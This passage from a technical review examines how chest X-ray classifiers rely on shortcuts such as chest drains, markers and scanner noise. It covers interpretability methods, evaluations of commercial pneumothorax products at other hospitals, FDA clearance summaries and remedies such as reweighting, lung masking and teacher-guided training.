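This is good evidence against using the location of the highlighted areas in a saliency map as a warning sign. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the thoracic region includes the drains, cables and pacemakers over the chest. A false alarm caused by a drain would have high enrichment and look anatomically plausible. Markers in the corners would lower the enrichment, but fewer than 3% of the 121-layer network's flags had enrichment below 1. No doctors read the maps in the study, so it doesn't show whether a person could learn more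 from them than a single number captures.

### Comparing maps across three models

A saliency map describes one patient. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, combined the maps of a whole test set in a method called OSCAR. It tests whether a disease model relies on signs of another attribute, such as the patient's sex, and where in the image those signs lie:

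1. Train two models to compare with the suspect one. The baseline model learns the same disease from data balanced for the attribute, and the attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself.
2. Make a saliency map for every test image with each of the three models.
3. Divide the images into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions of each map by their average saliency.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
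5. Measure how closely the suspect model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after removing from both whatever the baseline ranking predicts.
6. Map how much each region contributes to this match.

Step 5 computes a partial correlation. It regresses the suspect model's and the attribute model's region ranks separately on the baseline ranks, then correlates the two sets of residuals. A region strongly raises the partial correlation if both models rank it much higher, or both much lower, than the baseline predicts.

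The chest X-ray experiment used pleural effusion as the disease and sex as the attribute. The suspect model's 10,000 training images, all AP images from CheXpert, showed 4,975 women with effusion and 4,975 men without it. The exceptions were 25 men with effusion and 25 women without. On a balanced test set, a 50-layer network trained on these images classified only about 26% of images correctly in its worst group. Its partial correlation with the attribute model was 0.90 to 0.92, depending on how the team divided the images. The correlation fell towards zero as the team raised the share of exceptions in the training data from 0.5% to 40%. Photographs of faces (hair colour and gender) and brain scans (Alzheimer's disease and sex) also gave high correlations under strong skew.

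The maps from step 6 were less informative for X-rays than for faces. In face images, they highlighted the lower part of the face, a plausible place to find cues to gender, but in X-rays they spread over much of the chest. Achara and colleagues suggest the shadow of breast tissue as one explanation, but caution that the models may not rely on it.

Agreement between rankings is only indirect evidence of use, since two models can respond to different things in the same region. A more direct check is to weaken the identified regions inside the network and see whether its errors change. For faces, this raised the 50-layer network's accuracy in its worst group from 21% to 75%. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and it fell slightly with a second type of network.

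The team also trained linear probes to predict patients' sex from the 50-layer networks' features. The AUC was 0.92 for the skewed model and 0.91 for the balanced one, although the balanced model did much better in its worst group. As in Brown and colleagues' experiments with age, finding the information in a model's features was a poor indicator of whether the model used it.

OSCAR needs labels for the attribute, so it cannot discover an unsuspected artefact, though it can show an unexpected location for a suspected one. Achara and colleagues did not test it on drains or markers. A test for drains would need drain labels for patients with and without pneumothorax, and the method may not reliably separate a drain from the lung edge beside it. OSCAR also assumes that a given region shows roughly the same anatomy in every patient.

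### Reading MedCLIP layer by layer

Linear probes can also show at what depth a network's activations begin to separate groups of patients. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on images and reports. There was one probe after each of the network's 16 building blocks and one at the final averaging layer. The study trained the probes to predict pneumothorax, using ChestX-ray14 labels, and left the network unchanged. Because the probes were not trained to predict whether a patient had a drain, the study looked for the drain's influence by comparing patients with and without one.

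Confidence here is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. It stayed low in all groups up to block 13. After that, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 in patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 in the others. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher in those with a drain.

The researchers interpret the late rise in confidence as a sign of a small, localised shortcut, because small planted squares also affected later layers in Boland and colleagues' work. But confidence rose at the same depth in pneumothorax patients without a drain, so the collapsed lung itself could have caused the rise. The difference among patients without pneumothorax suggests a shortcut more strongly, but it is still ambiguous because a greater distance from 0.5 can also mean more certainty that the disease is absent.

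The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.028 is probably not comparable to the larger gaps in earlier studies. Both groups in the test set contain patients with and without pneumothorax, so each AUC presumably compares patients within the same group. Since either all or none of the patients in a group have a drain, its presence cannot help the model rank them. A model that relied heavily on drains could therefore still show little difference between the groups.

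The drain labels add further uncertainty. The detector that labelled the patients without pneumothorax reported drains in 10,494 of their 22,931 test images (46%), compared with 13% in the hand-labelled Munich collection, so many of these are probably false positives. The detector also missed a small drain in three of five images that the researchers examined. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, especially if the researchers picked them because they stood out.

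The probes were also poorly calibrated. In ChestX-ray14 they were overconfident for patients with and without drains, though slightly less so for those with drains. The probes trained to detect cardiomegaly in PadChest were the best calibrated, and those trained to detect pneumothorax, which is rare in that dataset, were the worst.

PadChest shows a clearer sign of a possible shortcut based on the manufacturer. Philips machines took 78 of the 82 test images with pneumothorax but only about half of the others. By the formula for a drain detector, ranking the images by manufacturer alone would give an AUC of 0.73. The final probe had an AUC of 0.875 overall, 0.801 among Philips images and 0.852 among those from the other manufacturer, Imaging Dynamics Company. One would expect an overall AUC above both separate ones if the probe generally gave Philips images higher scores, as in Zech and colleagues'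 pooled hospitals.

The AUC for the second manufacturer is very uncertain because it is based on only four pneumothorax images. Confidence rose early in the network for PadChest pneumothorax, which would fit a response to noise spread over the whole image. But the Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R" marker in the corner, and the researchers could not tell whether the noise or the marker mattered.

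A probe learns to predict a given label, so it cannot identify an artefact that nobody suspected. It also does not show that the model's diagnosis depends on the information the probe detects.

### Splitting activations into individual features

A sparse autoencoder can help identify possible artefacts without labels for them. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a tube.

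Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used an autoencoder on RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active for each image patch. They kept the 120 features that best separated training images with pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10, without seeing any drain labels.

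The team tried two sets of instructions. When they asked for tubes, drains, catheters and lines, 24 features scored 8 or more. When they asked for any cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax, 38 features scored 8 or more. Both lists included a feature for a drain running obliquely across the chest. The broader list also had features for ECG leads near the shoulders, burnt-in text and side markers at the top border, and a black padding strip at the bottom.

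These ratings show that RAD-DINO's activations contain the artefacts, but not that a diagnostic model uses them. To test whether one would, the team trained a linear pneumothorax classifier on RAD-DINO's activations for 1,152 CheXpert images. Half had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half had neither. The test set had 25 patients in each of four groups, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

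They then used the high-scoring features to find the activation directions that separate images with and without the artefacts, and penalised the classifier during training for relying on those directions. In several versions of this test, accuracy in the worst group matched or exceeded that of balanced training. This is fairly direct evidence that the classifier had used what the features represent. However, with 25 patients per group, one patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points. A classifier is also more likely to rely on a drain that perfectly predicts the label than on any real one.

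This method can find artefacts that the researchers did not name, such as the padding strip. The search was still partly guided, because the broader instructions also directed the language model to look for medical equipment. The method can miss an artefact that has no feature of its own, and the language model may describe a feature incorrectly.

### Failures tied to the signal

Faint differences in sharpness or noise have no shape that a person or a language model could recognise. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work at the X-ray software company AZmed, looked for these differences with the Fourier transform. It describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. They averaged the strength of the waves at each level of fineness to get a profile of each image. Broad shapes such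 as the heart affect the coarse end of the profile, and edges and noise affect the fine end. They then grouped images whose profiles had a similar shape, regardless of overall strength.

Networks were trained on CheXpert images to detect atelectasis, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion, then tested on images from all four main datasets. The AUC varied more between groups of images with different signal properties than between random groups of the same size and with the same share of disease, sometimes nearly twice as much. This suggests that signal properties are related to performance. The result held when the images were divided into anywhere from two to ten groups, and for three types of network.

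The most striking result was for effusion in ChestX-ray14, where the AUC was 0.645 in the worst group the method found. When the team divided the same images by age, sex or projection, the AUC stayed between 0.824 and 0.863, so a check based on ordinary metadata would not have revealed the failure.

That group is probably not coherent, however. Halimi and colleagues pooled all clusters of fewer than ten images into one set of outliers, and the AUC they report for the outliers in this test is also 0.645. The outliers have unusual profiles, which may differ from one another. AUC also varies more by chance in small groups than in large ones, so comparing the worst of several small groups with broad age groups favours the new method. The outliers did worse than the full test set in seven of nine external comparisons, but better for atelectasis and effusion in PadChest.

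Spectral grouping can reveal an unsuspected problem without labels for it, but it does not identify the artefact. Halimi and colleagues found no obvious visual or demographic explanation for the differences. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) planted a hospital tag in CheXpert Plus images and hid it from the analysis. A related method, which groups images by features from a separate network, recovered the tag. Because the tag was visible, a person looking through the group could identify it, but a slight change in noise would be much harder to identify this way.

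A poor result in a spectral group does not show that the model uses the signal as a shortcut. Blurred or noisy images may be harder to read, and the profile also depends on the patient, since a large effusion replaces the fine texture of the lung with a smooth white area. Researchers could separate these explanations by filtering ordinary images until their profiles match those of the poorly performing group. If the scores shifted in the same direction for patients with and without the disease, the model would be responding to the signal itself. A loss of useful detail should mainly bring the scores of diseased and healthy patients closer together.

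## Tests at other hospitals and of products in clinical use

An external test can expose a shortcut only if the artefact no longer predicts the disease at the new hospital. Associations that depend on one site's markers, greyscale processing or mix of patients usually do not hold at another hospital, which is probably why Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks and DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks lost accuracy.

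Other links hold across hospitals, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains and use portable machines and the AP projection for their sickest patients. With the drain rates given earlier, a detector that responded only to drains would have an AUC of 0.80 in the Munich collection. That is well above what it would reach for men or women in CheXpert, so a developer who built it at Stanford and tested it in Munich would see its score rise.

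Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, and separately Rudolph and colleagues, tested published networks in Munich. The networks had been developed without images from that hospital, yet chest drains still biased their results. An external AUC therefore depends partly on how many patients in the test set had already been treated with a drain.

A fall in AUC is ambiguous too, because hospitals also differ in labelling and disease severity. A difference in prevalence does not change the AUC by itself, but it changes the share of flagged images that actually show the disease. It also often comes with a difference in severity, which does affect the AUC.

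### Training on one public dataset and testing on the others

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of network on each of the four main datasets and tested every network on all four. They used only PA images, so projection cannot explain the results. This also excluded most bedside X-rays, and probably many patients with drains, so the experiment mainly concerns differences between hospitals.

The networks predicted cardiomegaly, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "no finding". The table gives the median AUC of the seven networks, averaged over these six labels, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

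| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.824 (0.742–0.848) | 0.631 (0.561–0.696) | 0.550 (0.475–0.613) | 0.612 (0.543–0.880) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.510 (0.498–0.582) | 0.873 (0.760–0.893) | 0.499 (0.475–0.741) | 0.700 (0.485–0.860) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 (0.484–0.538) | 0.637 (0.506–0.685) | 0.913 (0.869–0.921) | 0.873 (0.723–0.895) |
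| PadChest | 0.593 (0.533–0.646) | 0.538 (0.480–0.681) | 0.808 (0.806–0.830) | 0.941 (0.923–0.944) |

The largest fall in AUC, from 0.941 to 0.480, came when an EfficientNetV2-S network trained on PadChest was tested on MIMIC-CXR. The smallest, from 0.872 to 0.860, was for a 101-layer network trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest. The AUC rose in three cases. The largest rise, from 0.816 to 0.880, was for the 101-layer network trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest.

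Several medians are close to 0.5, so the networks could barely tell images showing even an enlarged heart or an effusion from normal ones. Shortcuts alone seem unlikely to lower performance this much, since Zech and colleagues' networks kept an AUC of about 0.7 or more at other hospitals. A mismatch in how the image files were prepared may have contributed, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar greyscale even if it never used the greyscale as a clue to disease.

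Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance depends more on the pair of datasets than on the type of network. This holds for tests on CheXpert, where every network trained elsewhere did poorly, but not for tests on PadChest, where networks trained on MIMIC-CXR ranged from 0.485 to 0.860. They used a single random seed, so part of this spread may be chance. PadChest also had only 48 images with pneumothorax, which left about five for testing, and those five determine a sixth of the average.

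The labels differ too. "Lung cancer" means any lung lesion in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and masses and nodules in the other two datasets. A network could lose accuracy on this label because its meaning changes between datasets.

The area under the precision–recall curve fell further than the AUC. Random guessing would give an area equal to the prevalence, which averages about 0.17 here because each image has one of six labels. Networks trained on PadChest scored 0.72 to 0.82 on PadChest images and 0.18 to 0.21 on CheXpert, barely above chance.

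Rafferty and Rajan also kept the alarm thresholds from the training hospital, as hospitals that install finished software usually must. A 50-layer network trained on ChestX-ray14 then flagged 99.9% of the positive images in MIMIC-CXR but cleared only 0.1% of the negative ones. Its AUC there was 0.664, so it still ranked images somewhat better than chance. But nearly all its scores had moved above the thresholds, so it would have raised an alarm for almost everyone.

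Good internal results can hide similarly large failures in some patient groups. A 161-layer network trained and tested on CheXpert had an AUC of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.597 for those under 40. Rafferty and Rajan link such gaps to how few patients from some groups the datasets contain. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because women outnumber men in their PadChest images but had a lower AUC (0.913 against 0.958).

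### Recognisable datasets and disputed labels

Rafferty and Rajan trained the same type of 161-layer network to name the dataset an image came from. It had an F1 score of 1.000 for MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, 0.982 for ChestX-ray14 and 0.921 for CheXpert. (The figures are not fully consistent. A specificity of 0.973 for CheXpert implies that the network wrongly assigned many images to it, yet the other three datasets lost almost none.)

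They suggest that disease models may exploit the same signatures and therefore fail elsewhere. The two experiments offer no direct evidence for this link and some weak evidence against it. Networks trained on other datasets generally did best on PadChest, which was among the easiest datasets to recognise, and worst on CheXpert, which was the hardest. This is only weak evidence because recognition was close to perfect for every dataset.

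Two radiologists then checked 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each label. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the public label.

| Public label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
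| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The percentages are uncertain because a single image changes each one by five points and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Still, of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the original report was consistent with the radiologist's reading in 64. This suggests that the labelling software made errors at a much higher rate than the roughly 6% that Wang and colleagues measured for pneumothorax labels in ChestX-ray14. Counting uncertain mentions as positive could explain part of the difference.

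The disputed labels also make the high internal scores look odd. On average, the radiologists rejected about 45% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. If those images are indistinguishable to a network from other images without the finding, even a perfect detector would have an average AUC of only 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.78, but the best network reached 0.893. Either the radiologists rejected some correct labels, perhaps because a frontal image does not show every finding, or the networks had learned something that accompanies the label but is not the finding.

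### A pneumothorax system with its own drain detector

Graf and colleagues showed early on that a pneumothorax model need not do worse on images without chest drains. Their combined system, described earlier, did almost equally well with and without them. A separate network detected drains in the full image, with an AUC on 2,977 images of 0.977 for standard drains and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, which are thin drains with a curled tip.

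The system shows that a small gap is possible, but the test set had only 39 undrained cases, too few to establish how small the gap was. The test was also not fully external, because the team had trained the part of the system that outlines the collapse on images from ChestX-ray14, the source of the test set.

The team's search for missed diagnoses in 20,000 examinations was closer to clinical use. It confirmed nine missed cases, 15% of those the system flagged. Nobody reviewed the 19,938 unflagged examinations, so it is unknown how many missed cases the system also overlooked. The system set aside every image with a detected drain, so the search also could not show how often the pneumothorax model raises false alarms in patients with drains.

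### A commercial product tested with and without drains

In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*, Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues (2022) tested an Annalise-AI product on 985 X-rays from four hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network. For each patient whose report mentioned a pneumothorax, they included the next patient without one who was X-rayed on the same machine, so that the diagnosis could not be predicted from the machine used. Up to three chest radiologists read each image. Annalise-AI paid for the study, and some of its staff took part.

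The table gives false alarms as the share of patients without pneumothorax whom the product flagged. "Other device" covers pacemakers, breathing tubes, central lines and similar devices.

| Patients | With / without pneumothorax | AUC | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 435 / 550 | 0.979 | 94.3% | 8.0% |
| Drain visible | 144 / 47 | 0.931 | 98.6% | 53.2% |
| No drain | 291 / 503 | 0.982 | 92.1% | 3.8% |
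| Other device visible | 148 / 174 | 0.978 | 95.3% | 11.5% |
| No other device | 287 / 376 | 0.981 | 93.7% | 6.4% |
| Lying down | 145 / 180 | 0.976 | 96.6% | 13.3% |
| Upright | 290 / 370 | 0.982 | 93.1% | 5.4% |
| Frontal view only | 311 / 373 | 0.977 | 95.2% | 11.5% |
| Frontal and side views | 124 / 177 | 0.988 | 91.9% | 0.6% |

The product flagged more than half of the patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. These patients made up 9% of those without pneumothorax but accounted for 25 of the 44 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for their false alarm rate is wide, from 38% to 68%, but is well above the 3.8% rate for patients without a drain.

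The product detected 92.1% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain, a much more reassuring result for untreated patients than those of the early audits of CheXNet. It missed 25 cases in all, 23 of them undrained. Many of these may have been missed because they were small, since sensitivity was 86.6% for collapses under 2 cm and 98.9% for larger ones.

Hillis and colleagues suggest that the false alarms may occur because the product uses the drain as evidence, or because it responds to traces of a pneumothorax that has resolved. False alarms were also common (58%) in patients with air under the skin, which often accompanies a pneumothorax. The product must also have used the lungs or other features, since it reached an AUC of 0.931 among patients who all had drains. A drain, or something associated with it, seems to raise scores, so that many patients with a drain but no pneumothorax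 exceed a threshold that works for other patients.

The higher rate of false alarms in patients lying down may have the same cause, if more of them had drains. Hillis and colleagues did not report results for combinations of posture and drain. They recorded whether each image was AP or PA, but grouped the results by whether there was also a side view, which bedridden patients seldom have.

### Other products

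*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID at a Tokyo hospital on X-rays of patients lying down. Each patient also had a CT scan within six hours of the X-ray, because CT shows small amounts of air far better. The researchers judged each side of the chest separately, and 114 sides had a pneumothorax while 340 did not.

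After adjustment for repeated measurements on the same patient, the software's sensitivity was 61.0% and its false alarm rate 5.7%. Sensitivity was 97.4% for air pockets deeper than 35 mm and 44.9% for smaller ones. Drains made little difference to detection. By the published counts, the software found 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%).

This is the best recent sign that a product can detect pneumothorax without relying on drains, but the uncertainty is about 17 percentage points either way. Drained pneumothoraces may also have been smaller by the time of the scan. If so, the product may have needed some help from the drains to detect them equally well. Skin folds caused ten of the 19 false alarms and external medical devices caused two. Nakamura and colleagues attribute none to a drain, though they don't give a false alarm rate for drained patients.

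Positioning had a clearer effect. The software found 7 of 15 pneumothoraces in rotated patients and 69 of 99 in the others, and the difference remained after adjustment for size. Rotation can hide or distort the lung edge, so the lower detection rate need not result from a shortcut.

A Danish study compared four products on 2,040 consecutive patients and grouped the results by how many abnormalities each image showed. The products were from Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. The table shows the range of false alarm rates across the products.

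| Finding | Normal image or one finding | Four or more findings |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease (fluid or other material in the air spaces) | 4–15% | 31–73% |
| Pleural effusion | 0–5% | 8–35% |
| Pneumothorax | 0–1% | 1–4% |

The products were therefore much less reliable for patients with the most abnormal chests. They may have treated general signs of illness as evidence of a specific disease, as the models did in Cooke and colleagues' editing experiment, but images of very abnormal chests are also harder to read. The low rates for pneumothorax do not contradict the Boston result, because a patient can have four findings and no chest drain. Plesner, one of the Danish researchers, argues in RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* that such software should not make diagnoses on its own.

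Newer comparisons confirm that products differ but provide little evidence about artefacts. Carey (2025), in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, describes a test of nine products approved for sale in Europe. Their sensitivity on the same 394 X-rays ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%. Differences in threshold might explain this spread, but differences between patients cannot. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compares two products on 1,707 X-rays by type of finding. It counts only abnormalities that a CT scan had confirmed and that radiologists could then see on the X-ray. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) reports results that varied between centres in two countries and recommends local testing before routine use. None of the three headline results is broken down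 by drain or projection.

### What clearance documents report

In the United States, a manufacturer can obtain clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In a letter to the manufacturer VUNO, the FDA classes the company's chest X-ray product as triage and notification software, which alerts radiologists to suspicious images so they can read them sooner.

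The published pass marks apply to overall performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes digests of clearance documents, lists those for Aidoc's BriefCase as an AUC above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. Hillis and colleagues used the same marks, which a product can meet while performing badly in a small subgroup. If the product they tested had flagged all 47 drained patients without pneumothorax, its overall specificity would still have been 88%.

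The marks can also hide poor detection of untreated cases. In Graf and colleagues' test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain. On a set like that, a product with an AUC of 1.0 for drained cases and 0.76 for the rest would score 0.952 overall and pass.

Some documents do report results by subgroup. According to Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, the product performed consistently across sex, age, manufacturer, and the size and location of the pneumothorax. Its clearance covers only PA images, which avoids differences in projection but excludes most bedridden patients. The FDA cleared another product, SmartChest, for both PA and AP images.

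The Innolitics digest for the product that Hillis and colleagues tested describes a test on 949 X-rays from four US hospital networks and mentions overall sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* lists MIMIC-CXR as one of two sources of test images. The public MIMIC-CXR labels do not distinguish drains from other devices, so comparing results with and without drains would have required new labels.

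None of these digests gives separate results for patients with and without chest drains, and none of the documents mentions a requirement to publish such results. The full summaries may contain more, and manufacturers may have submitted unpublished analyses to the FDA. A hospital that wants to know how well a product works on patients with chest drains may therefore have to ask the manufacturer or test the product on its own images.

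No evaluation or clearance document described here reports that a shortcut of this kind harmed a patient. The evaluations were unlikely to detect such harm, because the researchers ran the software on stored images and did not follow the patients' outcomes. If triage software raises a false alarm for a patient already treated with a chest drain, it mainly delays the reading of someone else's X-ray. If it misses an untreated pneumothorax, that patient's X-ray keeps its usual place in the queue. The risk would be greater if doctors took the absence of an alert as a sign that the lungs were normal.

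## Trials of remedies

A remedy for a shortcut should improve results for patients in whom the shortcut misleads the model, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax. It will usually also lower the score on ordinary test images, where the shortcut helps. In the earlier odds calculation, even a perfect remedy would lower the AUC on such images from 0.81 to 0.67. A trial therefore needs to report results for ordinary images and, separately, for images that show the artefact without the disease or the disease without the artefact.

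### Rebalancing the training data

Before training starts, researchers can weight the images so that drains no longer correlate with pneumothorax. With the proportions from that calculation, 1,000 training images include 375 with both pneumothorax and a drain, 125 with pneumothorax only, 125 with a drain only and 375 with neither. If each image's error is multiplied by 250 and divided by the size of its group, images in the large groups have a weight of 0.67 and those in the small groups a weight of 2, so all four groups have equal influence. The best prediction for a suspicious lung is then 0.67 with or without a drain, instead of 0.86 with one and 0.40 without.

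Unequal weights make training noisier because the result depends mostly on fewer images. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this effect, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these 1,000 images, it is 750. If drains were present in 95% of pneumothorax cases and 5% of the others, the weights would be 0.53 and 10, and the effective sample size would fall to 190. If drains were present in every pneumothorax case and no others, the two small groups would be empty and no weights could help.

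Weights may also have little effect on a large network that memorises the rare images, as the models in Puli and colleagues' experiment memorised exceptions. Once the network fits an image almost perfectly, that image has little influence on further training, whatever its weight.

Balancing the data improved results for the worst group in Fel and colleagues' small experiment on chest drains, but internal AUC was lower in Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort.

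Rebalancing requires artefact labels for patients with and without the disease. The hand-made drain labels for ChestX-ray14 leave out patients without the disease, so researchers have to label more images or rely on a drain detector.

### Masking everything but the lungs

Masking removes markers and borders without requiring artefact labels. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) measured how it affects performance on ordinary images. They adapted MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, to find the lungs, and applied it to 10,486 images from ChestX-ray14. A tight mask kept a narrow margin around the lungs, and a loose mask kept a wider one that included more of the heart and chest wall.

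| Input to the 50-layer network | Average AUC for five findings | AUC for pneumonia | AUC for recognising normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.794 | 0.711 | 0.772 |
| Loose mask | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.791 |
| Tight mask | 0.786 | 0.694 | 0.769 |

The drop in performance was small, and for the loose mask it was within the variation between repeated runs. The improvement for normal images did not appear in a second, 121-layer network. Miao and colleagues conclude that the mask should suit the network and the clinical aim. They divided the data by image, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have raised all the scores.

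This experiment does not show whether masking removed any shortcut. All the images came from ChestX-ray14, the team did not compare images with and without a particular artefact, and pneumothorax was not among the five findings. A lung mask would still leave most of a chest drain in view, along with the noise and contrast that Dack and Dai's network used to identify an image's source dataset from the heart and lungs alone.

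Some evidence suggests that masking helps when combined with other measures. In a 2022 study described by Boland and colleagues, Ben Ahmed's team cropped images to the lungs and applied other steps such as normalisation and rotation. Together, these steps made a pneumonia model less dependent on biases in its training data, on both internal and external data, but the developers had to know which shortcuts to expect.

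### Learning from a small, cleaner dataset

Changes to the training procedure can leave the full image intact, as in Jabbour and colleagues' pretraining and the retraining with RoentMod images. In both cases, extra training images may explain part of the gain. Boland and colleagues tested a different approach, in which a network trained on a small dataset without the artefact guides one trained on a larger dataset with the artefact.

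The 2,914 training images came from CheXpert, half with pneumothorax and half labelled as having no finding. The team added one of three artefacts: faint random noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a varying place. The noise represented differences between scanners, and the squares represented hospital tags and medical devices. The artefact was equally common in test images with and without pneumothorax.

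The noise affected the earliest layers of a network, and the squares affected mainly later ones. The evidence for both effects was that linear probes on an 18-layer network were more confident than those on a network trained on the unaltered images. A likely reason for the difference is that early layers can detect a texture directly, whereas a square must be built from simpler features.

The remedy therefore acts on many layers:

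1. Set aside 20% of the training images, leave the artefact out of them, and train one network on them (the teacher).
2. Freeze the teacher and train probes on its layers to predict pneumothorax.
3. Train a second network (the student) on the remaining images, which contain the artefact. Penalise it for wrong diagnoses and for differences between its own probes' predictions and the teacher's.

The student's training error is

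L = L_CE + Σᵢ D_KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

Here L_CE is the ordinary log loss, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and the teacher's predictions at layer i. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two predictions agree. If noise makes the student predict a 0.95 probability of pneumothorax at an early layer where the teacher predicts 0.60, the penalty for that layer is 0.33.

The first table gives AUCs after training with a perfect link between artefact and pneumothorax. A network trained without any planted artefact had an AUC of 0.754 on unaltered Stanford images and 0.737 on MIMIC-CXR.

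| Planted artefact | Altered Stanford images, ordinary training | Altered Stanford images, with teacher | Unaltered Stanford images, ordinary training | Unaltered Stanford images, with teacher | MIMIC-CXR, ordinary training | MIMIC-CXR, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.491 | 0.741 | 0.461 | 0.733 |
| Fixed square | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.599 | 0.749 | 0.548 | 0.759 |
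| Moving square | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.704 | 0.763 | 0.688 | 0.763 |

The teacher restored nearly all the lost performance, and the students did about as well as a network trained without the artefact. Matching only the final outputs was much less effective, with AUCs of 0.606 to 0.684 on the altered images. Matching five intermediate layers worked about as well as matching all 17.

Boland and colleagues also compared their method with two training methods that focus on difficult images. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) divides the images by disease and artefact and keeps increasing the weight of the group with the largest error. Just Train Twice trains a network once, then trains again with more weight on the images the first network got wrong, so it needs no artefact labels for the training images.

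The next table shows the difference in sensitivity between images in which the artefact and disease are paired as in training and images in which they are not. A value of 0 means the artefact makes no difference to sensitivity, and 1 means the network detects every case in one group and none in the other.

| Training | Noise, 95% link | Fixed square, 95% link | Moving square, 95% link | Noise, 75% link | Fixed square, 75% link | Moving square, 75% link |
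|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| GroupDRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| With teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

GroupDRO and Just Train Twice barely helped when the link between artefact and diagnosis was strong. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to them, because the team used their inventors' recommended settings without adjusting them for X-rays. The teacher's advantage was smaller at a link of 75%, which is closer to the link between drains and pneumothorax. For noise, however, the difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.36, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

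The main doubt about this method is whether anyone can supply a clean enough dataset. Boland and colleagues' clean images had no planted artefacts, but they came from CheXpert, where about half of the pneumothorax patients have a chest drain. A teacher trained on them could pass the drain shortcut on to the student. Using the method against drains would require a few hundred images in which drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. The student did noticeably worse even when only 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax images contained the noise or the fixed square.

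The results tables also omit the teacher's AUC on the test images. If the teacher did almost as well as the student, the larger dataset added little, and a developer could use the teacher instead.

### Showing the network where the disease is

A hand-drawn outline of the collapsed lung shows a network which part of the image is relevant. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such location labels make networks rely less on misleading features.

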